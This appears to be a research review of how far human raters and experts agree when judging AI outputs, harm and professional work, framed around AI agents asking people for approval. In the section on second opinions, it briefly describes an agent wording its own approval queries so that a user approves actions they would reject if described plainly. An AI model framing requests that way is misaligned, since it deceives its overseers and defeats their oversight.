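| Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters; held-out raters | Screened; not screened | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | No filter on agreement; no ties or weakest preferences | About 63% |
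| Dubois and colleagues | One crowdworker with a majority of three | 16 of 34 applicants passed a test; forced choice | 66% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers with each other | Helpfulness; safety; one overall preference | 69%; 67%; 62% |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | 58 people, mostly graduate students | With ties; without ties | 63%; 81% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two people per pair, from a graduate course | With ties; without ties (calculated) | 59%; about 72% |
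| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Three to five raters per pair | No tie option; before and after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.489; 0.878 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five raters per pair | No tie option; after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Four raters per pair | With ties; unfiltered | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Three to five raters per pair | Preferences inferred from scores; unfiltered | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
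| *PrivacyAlign* | Raters of AI agents' responses | 3,516 labels on 1,350 pairs | 78.1%; kappa 0.606 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Three raters per pair | Three possible answers | Kappa 0.52 |

### Close pairs

Agreement probably depends most on how hard the comparison is. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80 percent when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. The same researchers applied the same standard in both cases, so the difference comes from the pairs. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95 percent. That figure isn't evidence of 95 percent accuracy, because discussion can lead one person to give way to another as well as clear up a misreading.

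*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that, excluding ties, people and GPT-4 agreed about 70 percent of the time when the two chatbots were evenly matched and nearly always when one was far better.

Raters in RLHF tend to compare similar answers because, as Lambert explains, developers prefer to collect comparisons between answers from the model they are training or from closely related models. Bai and colleagues also expected the best answers to become harder to pick out as the quality of models' answers improves. Agreement rates can therefore fall from one project to the next even when the raters are just as good.

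Similar answers can also hide differences between people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model writes only secular replies, comparing them can't show that difference. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences varied widely within each country, while the English answers of 21 language models clustered around secular and individualist values. Asking one model for four replies that represent diverse values produced a much wider choice. The resulting dataset includes 2,582 prompts with answers that at least ten people judged, so other researchers can study disagreement over answers that differ in meaningful ways.

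### Screening raters, and scoring instead of choosing

Selecting raters for agreement raises the agreement rate less than one might expect. Dubois and colleagues accepted only the 16 of 34 applicants who matched an author's choices more than 70 percent of the time, and still got an agreement rate of 66 percent. Part of the explanation may be that the test had just 25 questions, so an applicant who would match the author 65 percent of the time in the long run has about a 30 percent chance of passing it by luck.

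The unscreened InstructGPT raters agreed with each other more than the screened ones did, so high agreement is possible without screening. This doesn't show that screening reduces agreement, because the two groups may have judged different answers. Screening raters for agreement with the researchers also favors people who share the researchers' tastes, which is useful if the raters are there to apply those tastes but less useful if they are supposed to represent users.

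Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people choose between two answers and also score each one, to test whether choosing is easier, as researchers often assume. Raters agreed on 59 percent of pairs when choosing (kappa 0.40) and on 54 percent when the higher-scored answer was counted as the preferred one (kappa 0.38). But the two raters favored opposite answers less often when scoring (14 percent of pairs) than when choosing (19 percent). Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that neither format gives better data overall.

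Scoring answers and choosing between them can give different results, however. In that experiment, a person's scores and direct choice agreed only 60 percent of the time, though they contradicted each other outright in 12 percent of cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an earlier finding that preferences inferred from ratings and from rankings disagree significantly. One reason is that scores are coarse. In the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues found that when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

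### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted disputed pairs by cause. They listed ten causes after examining 100 pairs from each of their two datasets, and three of them then classified 50 more pairs from each, allowing several causes per pair. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38 percent of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 44 percent of those from HelpSteer2. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53.

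Formatting accounted for 20 percent of disputes in MultiPref and 32 percent in HelpSteer2. Prompts with more than one sensible reading accounted for 20 percent in MultiPref and 22 percent in HelpSteer2. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One model described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other acted like one by displaying a command prompt. Mistakes in an answer, which raters may overlook or weigh differently, contributed to 14 percent of disputes in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. MultiPref also had many disputes about refusals, including 20 percent in which both answers declined the request in different ways.

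Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect people's preferences rather than careless labeling. The evidence only partly supports this. They inferred the causes from the texts, but two answers may differ in length without that difference having decided anyone's vote. They also agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Finally, they didn't count a pair as disputed if everyone had at most a slight preference, and guessing is probably most common in those cases.

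Other results suggest a good deal of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and chose the same answer only 68 percent of the time, so stable differences in taste can't explain all the disagreement between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that when the same people both chose between answers and scored them, most of the pairs they disagreed on when choosing were not ones they disagreed on when scoring. Stiennon and colleagues raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent by taking the most common choice of three raters. Voting cancels out individual mistakes, but it wouldn't help much if opinion on the disputed pairs were evenly split.

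People can also agree because they like the same style, which raises agreement without making their ratings more accurate. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* tended to prefer longer answers. They rated a small model trained on human feedback slightly above ChatGPT, probably because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

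### What the 60 to 75 percent range measures

The range describes how often two people make the same choice between AI answers that someone selected for comparison. The rates average over easy and hard pairs, and they depend heavily on the mix. An agent's question about whether to delete a shared branch comes from outside that mix. It may be much clearer than the average comparison, or it may depend on facts the person doesn't have.

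A preference also only compares two answers, while an approval requires judging whether an action is acceptable. Two programmers could disagree about which of two cleanup plans is neater and both refuse to run either. The HelpSteer raters could reject both answers, but the researchers excluded those judgements from the preference data. So we can't work out the catch rate or false alarm rate of someone who approves actions from how often raters agree on preferences.

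Length and ambiguous prompts are among the most common causes of disagreement, and raters have to guess what a stranger wanted. The agreement figures therefore probably understate how useful a user's answer is when an AI system asks what that user wants. But they are not a reason to expect the user to notice a dangerous command.

The raters for *PrivacyAlign* did a task closer to an overseer's, because they also marked whether each agent's response leaked private information. They agreed on this 78.4 percent of the time. But they saw only the finished responses, not the agent's earlier steps or the memories it had used, which an overseer may need when deciding whether the agent should go ahead.

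## How far do people agree on what is harmful, and is disagreement an error?

People tend to agree about requests that are plainly harmless or plainly dangerous, and to disagree more about the ones in between. Experts don't necessarily agree more than other people. Three psychiatrists who scored the same AI answers about mental health, for example, agreed only weakly. Some of this disagreement comes from mistakes, some from differences in values, and some from people answering without a settled view. When an AI system needs to know whether an action would be harmful, a second opinion can correct a mistake but helps much less with the other two causes.

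### Judging requests, answers and refusals

A safety rater may judge a user's request, the AI's answer, or the AI's decision to refuse. To judge a request, the rater has to imagine who is asking and what a helpful answer would contain. Judging an answer requires less imagination, but the rater still has to guess what the user will do with it.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). A language model had written eleven versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from innocent to unmistakably harmful, and the researchers took almost two-thirds of the 150 from the three middle levels of harm. Ratings varied most on requests of middling to fairly high harm. One divisive request asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. The person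 asking could be a clinician or someone in danger. Because the researchers favored the middle levels, the dataset shows where people disagree, but not how often they would disagree about ordinary requests.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 people in the United States judge a chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations in which testers had tried to provoke it. Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of company policy, such as promoting a brand. A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question. About 60 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

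The company's safety experts also labeled these conversations, and the raters' majority label differed from theirs on 34 percent. In most of these cases (30 percent of all conversations), the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". If the experts were right, the majority missed a large share of the unsafe conversations. But the experts also write the raters' guidelines, so they have more authority on whether a reply breaks a company rule about political content than on whether it would hurt anyone.

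Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters from several age and ethnic groups to see whether some groups agreed among themselves more than others. Some did, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters scored highest on a measure of inter-rater reliability. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Each ethnic group had only 13 to 25 raters, so these results are weak evidence of which group is more reliable.

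A rater's background is also a weak guide to their ratings. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Together, the traits they measured explained about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when they allowed traits to interact. Features of the request explained 27 percent. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation was between requests, which limits how much any personal trait could explain. Even so, knowing a person's age, education and politics would do little to help an AI system predict how that person would judge a particular request.

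In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the three psychiatrists practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, then separately scored 360 AI answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and the severity of possible harm. Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and anything below 0.40 is poor under a common guideline.

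The disagreements look smaller when measured in points. On average, a score differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by about half a point, slightly more than if two had given the same score and the third had been one point away. Like kappa, the intraclass correlation falls when the items are similar, so it would be low if most of the answers were about equally good. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about answers on attention disorders, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points, a statistically significant but modest difference.

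Refusing to help can also do harm. Jafari and colleagues note that a generic disclaimer may feel dismissive to someone in distress and may leave a person in crisis without information they need. Two raters can therefore agree that an answer would be risky and still disagree about whether to withhold it.

People probably agree more when the question is narrower. "Does this message reveal Anna's diagnosis?" leaves less room for disagreement than "Is this message harmful?" The raters in the previous section who judged whether an agent's response leaked private information agreed 78 percent of the time, although both the task and the raters were different.

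### People who contradict themselves

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers rarely report whether each person keeps the same view over time (self-consistency).

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, and 404 people completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, people departed from their own usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, and did so more often when some features favored one patient and some the other.

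A person choosing at random would score about 36 percent on this measure, since one option will come up more often than the other by luck. A score of 20 percent is therefore more than halfway to guessing. If everyone is equally changeable, it also means that people give the same answer on two occasions about 68 percent of the time. An earlier, smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), repeated kidney choices over ten sessions and also found signs that people changed how they decided.

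These were lay people making hypothetical choices, and a doctor who allocates kidneys may choose more consistently. But many questions that an AI system might ask about harm also involve trade-offs the person has never had to make.

### Do harm ratings reflect real opinions?

Ghafouri and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't reflect a stable opinion. They used two existing datasets. In PluriHarms, people rated requests, and in PRISM, people from 75 countries scored chatbots' answers. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) and 136 of 683 in PRISM (19.9 percent) were inconsistent.

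Some raters gave very different scores to the same text or to similar texts. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two requests for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, giving one 100 for harm and the other 0.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. In PRISM, 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt but answers that weren't identical, so a careful rater might have had reason to score them differently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. An appendix that applies the same thresholds to a much larger pool of PRISM pairs gives a rate of 55 percent.

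In PluriHarms, all 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful than the other in four of those pairs, so different scores were the right response. They judged the requests in the other three pairs equivalent, but a person's two scores for these differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases and by more than 30 points in 17 percent.

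Even these three pairs may not be perfectly equivalent. Raters as a group scored one of the reactor requests 15 points above the other, perhaps because it mentioned ignoring alarms. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree. In their follow-up survey, 13 percent of participants also changed their scores with the wording, but that was only two people out of 15.

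To find out why people contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person gave the same exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 cases to raters having no real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real opinion that hadn't settled. In one case of a preference formed on the spot, a person scored a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54. The reply may have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

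These explanations are interpretations. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at each exchange and asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, so it isn't surprising that they put every contradiction about a greeting in the "no preference" group. They also selected only contradictory cases, so, as they acknowledge, the results can't show how often raters in general have no real preference.

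Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm verdict on 18.6 percent of PluriHarms requests. To identify those raters, they compared how much each person's scores varied within a topic, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated majority votes by panels of five.

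According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. If those counts are out of all 150 requests, removing the less consistent raters changed 11 percent of verdicts, and the 18.6 percent may come from adding the two counts. Removing any group of raters would probably change some verdicts, because the dataset contains so many borderline requests.

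The consistency measure can also penalize careful raters. PluriHarms includes mild and severe requests on the same topic, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will give scores that vary within the topic and can be counted as inconsistent, while a rater who gives every request about privacy the same high score looks consistent. The result therefore doesn't establish that the more consistent raters were better judges of harm.

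Many of the contradictions could simply be due to inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that the inconsistencies varied with the wording and type of content. But a rater can pass an attention check and lose concentration later. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in other datasets and whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better models. Their evidence does show that a change of wording can noticeably change a sizeable minority of harm ratings.

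### Mistakes, values and unsettled views

When two people disagree about whether something is harmful, one of them may have made a mistake. Aroyo and colleagues discarded 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Careful raters also occasionally overlook something or are wrong about what a chemical or a command does.

Two people who disagree may instead have different values or standards. One of Jafari and colleagues' scales measured whether an answer was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist scored 92 percent of the answers as 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 answers that the second psychiatrist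 scored as 4, the first scored 163 as 2, a pattern that random slips wouldn't produce.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible approaches to their work. The interviews support this for the scale about AI's limits, but less clearly for the other scales. The paper describes 5 on the harm scales as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so it is unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist thought the answers were the most dangerous or the least. Some of the disagreement might have disappeared if the instructions had specified whether an answer must contain a reminder.

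Both people may also lack a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political questions bore little relation to their earlier answers. People often answer survey questions to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Raters also have to answer because their job requires it.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give each explanation. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement between raters often reflects real ambiguity in the material, and that reducing everyone's answers to one "true" label discards this information. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) makes a similar case and proposes the term "human label variation" for disagreement that arises because more than one answer is plausible.

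Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, apply this argument to AI training. They showed 20 Malaysians prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, with three AI answers to each, and asked which answers were acceptable. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two answers each won majority approval, but a system that keeps only the top answer would discard the others. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

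The 79 percent figure doesn't show that the discarded answers reflect distinct points of view. Participants accepted 65 percent of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority approval. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For example, some people accepted an answer because it explained the tension between Malay as the national language and the habits of private companies, though the vote would have discarded that answer. But Chua and colleagues present such reasons as illustrations, and don't say how common they are. People can also accept several answers without disagreeing, since everyone may accept the same two.

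Other studies suggest that a good deal of apparent variety in people's judgments is error. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and gave a reason for each label. They later reviewed their own and each other's reasons, and could change their minds. Some real differences of interpretation remained, but the review also exposed many mistakes that had looked like legitimate variety. The task did not involve harm, where people can less easily recognize a reason as wrong.

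Kraus and Kroll take a middle position and say that whether a disagreement reflects an error depends on the task. If two people count how often a name appears in a document and get different totals, at least one has miscounted. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, their different experiences may explain it. Kraus and Kroll add that people also make ordinary mistakes on subjective tasks, so not every answer is equally valid. A question about harm often has a factual part and a part that depends on values. People may disagree about whether a message will upset its recipient, or agree that it will and disagree about whether that is a good reason not to send it.

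### What repeated questions can show

Asking people the same question twice can show how much of their disagreement lasts. Suppose half of a large group always calls an action harmful and the other half always calls it safe. Two people chosen at random will agree half the time, even though each person gives the same answer every time. If everyone instead answers by flipping a coin, two people will still agree half the time, but each person will repeat their earlier answer only half the time.

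For yes-or-no questions, let S be average self-consistency and A the agreement rate between different people. Let D be the variance between people in how likely each is to say "yes" to a given question, averaged over the questions. If a person's two answers are independent apart from that underlying tendency, then

S − A = 2D

Suppose people disagree with each other on 30 percent of questions, and give a different answer on 20 percent when asked again. The 10-point gap reflects lasting differences between people. If there is no gap, the data give no sign of such differences. People who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, which makes the gap too large.

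The two rates must come from the same people and questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That many repeats is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to measure self-consistency precisely. A rater who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeated items could have a true self-consistency rate of about 56 to 94 percent.

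Repetition alone also can't distinguish all the explanations, but showing people the relevant facts or asking for their reasons can separate some that it can't. The table gives the result one would usually expect.

| Cause of the disagreement | The same person answers again | The person first sees the relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| A momentary lapse | Usually corrects the answer | Corrects the answer |
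| A lasting false belief | Repeats the answer | Often changes it |
| A difference in values | Repeats the answer | Usually keeps it |
| No settled view | May give either answer | May form a view |

A person who changes their answer may have corrected a slip, never had a view, or thought about the question and changed their mind. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. These participants may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers couldn't tell which from the choices alone, and would need to ask people for their reasons.

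People's answers can also move closer together without anyone having been wrong at first. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later scored 250 of the texts again. In the first round, the correlations between raters were at most 0.24. In the second, the correlation between these two was 0.68. Each rater's second scores matched the other's better than they matched that rater's own first scores. The two may have developed a shared idea of what "subjective" meant. Part of the increase was probably inevitable, because some of the 250 texts had first-round scores more than 50 points apart, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second measurement.

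### When a second opinion helps

If mistakes cause the disagreement, asking more people works well. Suppose three people each have a 20 percent chance of getting a question wrong, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be wrong about 10 percent of the time, half as often as one person. If people share a false belief, the AI system would do better to look up the fact or ask someone with different knowledge.

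If people have different values, a larger panel only measures opinion more precisely. Suppose 60 percent of people consider an action harmful and 40 percent don't. The majority of a panel of three will call it harmful about 65 percent of the time, and the majority of a very large panel almost always will. That is useful if the system needs to know what most people think, but it doesn't show that the other 40 percent are wrong.

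Here it matters who has the right to decide. A fourth psychiatrist couldn't settle whether every answer should include a reminder that it comes from an AI, and averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a score that neither psychiatrist would have chosen. The people responsible for a counselling service can settle it by making a rule. Raters can then check whether an answer contains the reminder, and their answers to that narrower question can be right or wrong. An AI system should therefore work out whose decision it is before asking more people. (Whether that right is a reason to defer to someone who is less accurate than the system is a separate question.)

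If nobody has a settled view, a panel of three is no better than one person, because the majority of three coin flips is as random as a single flip. The wording of the query may then decide the result. A user might approve "tidying up unused branches" and reject "permanently deleting shared branches", even if both describe the same command. An agent that writes its own queries can therefore get approval for actions the user would have rejected if they had been described more plainly.

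In such cases, the agent can describe the consequences and give the user time to form a view, or take a reversible step if the decision can't wait.

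## How often do experts agree, and how often are they right?

An AI system that doubts a layperson's answer can ask a specialist, but specialists don't agree with each other much more often than paid raters do when comparing chatbot answers. Two professionals comparing work in their own field agree about 71 percent of the time, and two physicians checking medical advice agree about 78 percent of the time. When pathologists read breast biopsies, they match a panel of leading specialists on 96 percent of invasive cancers but only 48 percent of cases of one borderline diagnosis. An AI system that settles the clear cases itself will mostly ask people about borderline ones.

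### Professionals judging AI work

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. Other experts in the same occupation then compared an AI model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 70.8 percent of the time. That figure counts a tie from one expert and a winner from the other as half an agreement, so choosing at random among the three verdicts would score about 56 percent.

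Experts agreed most often on the weakest models, whose work they could easily tell from a professional's. Part of that agreement is chance, because GPT-4o won only one comparison in eight. Two experts who each picked it at random that often, with no ties, would agree 78 percent of the time. When a new group of experts rated work on which GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23 percent of their ratings.

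Physicians did a narrower task for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice from AI models. They marked whether an answer met a stated criterion, such as one about seeking missing information or referring emergencies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases, and since nearly every case had just two physicians, any two agreed about 78 percent of the time. But they marked 77 percent of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree 65 percent of the time, so kappa was just under 0.4. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of items, with a kappa of 0.51.

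Choosing a different physician would not have changed much. Differences in the physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in their marks, and removing seven outliers' votes lowered the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The physicians may still have differed in accuracy, since two equally strict physicians can fail different answers.

In one part of the data, physicians had separately labeled each conversation by the kind of uncertainty it contained. Disagreement was 28 percent where the user had left out facts or phrased the question ambiguously, but 13.4 percent where medical knowledge itself was uncertain, almost the same as where nothing was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that supplying the missing information could reduce disagreement.

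The result for medical uncertainty is weaker evidence than it looks. Average disagreement in this part of the data is 19.2 percent, exactly the figure for HealthBench's criteria on hedging, so the cases probably all come from those criteria. If so, the physicians were judging whether an answer expressed suitable doubt, and two doctors can agree on that while disagreeing about the treatment.

Experts can agree almost perfectly when the question is concrete enough. For *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, pairs of raters with relevant expertise gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on a criterion 99.8 percent of the time. HealthBench's criteria are also pass-or-fail, so the format alone can't explain why its raters agreed less often. Checking whether a report contains a particular figure is probably easier than checking whether advice was appropriate. By contrast, in *Frontier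 AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people awarded partial credit for answers to business cases, and two people's scores fell within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7 percent of the time.

### Automated graders beside the experts

Many of these projects also had a language model do the grading. The HealthBench comparisons use an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives equal weight to criteria met and not met.

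| Source | What they judged | Experts with each other | Automated grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of professional work is better | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *MeditronFO* (2026) | HealthBench criteria | F1 0.672 | F1 0.698 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | HealthBench criteria, 52 English cases | F1 0.728 | F1 0.667 to 0.674 |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Business cases, scores within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |
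| *MKA* | Pass-or-fail criteria | 99.8% | 96.2% |

The graders come close to the experts' agreement with each other, and in *MeditronFO*, an open project on medical language models, the grader exceeded it. Whether that makes a grader as accurate as an expert depends on the mistakes they share. Suppose that experts are right with probability p, the grader is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. The grader then agrees with an expert with probability

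pq + (1−p)(1−q)

If each question has two possible answers, errors are independent, and experts do better than guessing, a grader with accuracy q agrees with an expert as often as two experts with accuracy p agree with each other, p² + (1−p)², only when q = p. A more accurate grader agrees with experts more often than that. But language models learn from what people write, so a grader may also agree with experts because it repeats their mistakes.

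### When experts write the answer key

Some tests avoid the problem by using questions that specialists have already answered. The specialists' solutions then become the standard, and two checks in 2026 found many faults in them.

One of these tests is Humanity's Last Exam, for which experts in many fields wrote original questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt. Most of the failures they traced came from a faulty question or reference answer. The model scored 47 percent on the original 202 questions and 79 percent on the 116 that remained after the review.

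The review was likely to favor the model. The physicists reviewed only questions the model had failed, so they could not find wrong reference answers that the model shared. They could also see the model's answers, which may have influenced some of their verdicts.

The same team's results for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and other condensed matter, are better evidence about experts. Reviewers repaired 29 of the questions and dropped one. Many repairs in this project supplied a missing assumption or convention. The experts who wrote those questions may have understood the physics, but another expert could reasonably have answered differently. An AI system's questions to a human can also leave out an assumption or convention needed to answer them.

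In *TheoPhysEval*, Ramesh Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, and the answers are mostly numbers that nobody could guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, even though these were specialists working on problems they had chosen themselves. Astra's answer was correct in every case.

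Shared mistakes are less of a worry with answers like these, because two faulty calculations rarely produce the same long decimal. If Astra and a physicist get the same number, both are very probably right, unless they used the same faulty formula.

### Breast biopsies

Medicine has some of the most careful measurements of expert error. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 practicing pathologists in eight US states each read slides from 60 biopsies. The researchers compared the resulting 6,900 diagnoses with those agreed on by three leading specialists, who had first read every slide independently and then discussed their differences.

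The four possible diagnoses, from least to most serious, were benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Overall, the pathologists' diagnoses matched the panel's 75.3 percent of the time.

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists matched it | Too severe | Too mild | Panel members matched it before discussion |
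|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

The published counts also give catch rates and false alarm rates, which depend heavily on what counts as an alarm, even for the same pathologists and slides. If the job is to flag invasive cancer, the catch rate is 96 percent and the false alarm rate is about 1 percent. If the job is to flag atypia or anything worse, the catch rate falls to 82 percent and the false alarm rate rises to 13 percent.

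Some of these "errors" may be the panel's mistakes. Its members initially agreed unanimously on only 75 percent of slides, and Elmore and colleagues note that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. On 17 slides, the panel had been divided and its diagnosis differed from the pathologists' most common one. Using the pathologists' diagnosis for those slides instead made little difference to the results.

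In a 2017 study by Jackson and colleagues, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists read the same biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53 percent of the time. So differences in how pathologists define atypia don't fully explain why they disagree about it.

Pathologists had some idea of when they might be wrong. They wanted a second opinion on 36 percent of their readings and agreed with the panel on 63 percent of those, compared with 82 percent of the rest. Wanting a second opinion was a useful but far from reliable sign of error, since pathologists did not want one on nearly half of the readings that differed from the panel's.

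Second opinions seem to improve accuracy. *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection* describes a comparison of Chinese laboratories that scored stained breast cancer samples. Single readings matched the reference 81 percent of the time, and readings that included a second opinion matched it 91 percent of the time.

### Experts judging each other's work

In 2014 and 2021, the conference NeurIPS tested how repeatable its peer review was by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted (49.5 percent in 2014 and 50.6 percent in 2021).

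That may not be much worse than the figures for physicians and pathologists. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, and half of the papers it accepts are also accepted by the other. The two committees then agree on 75 percent of all submissions and disagree on 25 percent. Kappa would be 0.33, slightly below the HealthBench figure. Most of the agreement is on papers that both committees reject.

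Kim and colleagues also ran their own study, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms independently. The two scientists agreed 85.8 percent of the time on whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. When both thought it was, they agreed 59.9 percent of the time on its significance, which they rated on a three-level scale.

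The scientists rated most criticisms as correct, so they would have agreed about 80 percent of the time by chance, and kappa was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which was 0.82, or "almost perfect". But an AI system asks an expert to check its work in order to find mistakes. If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, the published figures imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time.

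Scientists rated 92 percent of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer as correct, compared with 79 percent of those from the worst. Part of this gap is expected, because the same scientists chose which reviewers were best and worst.

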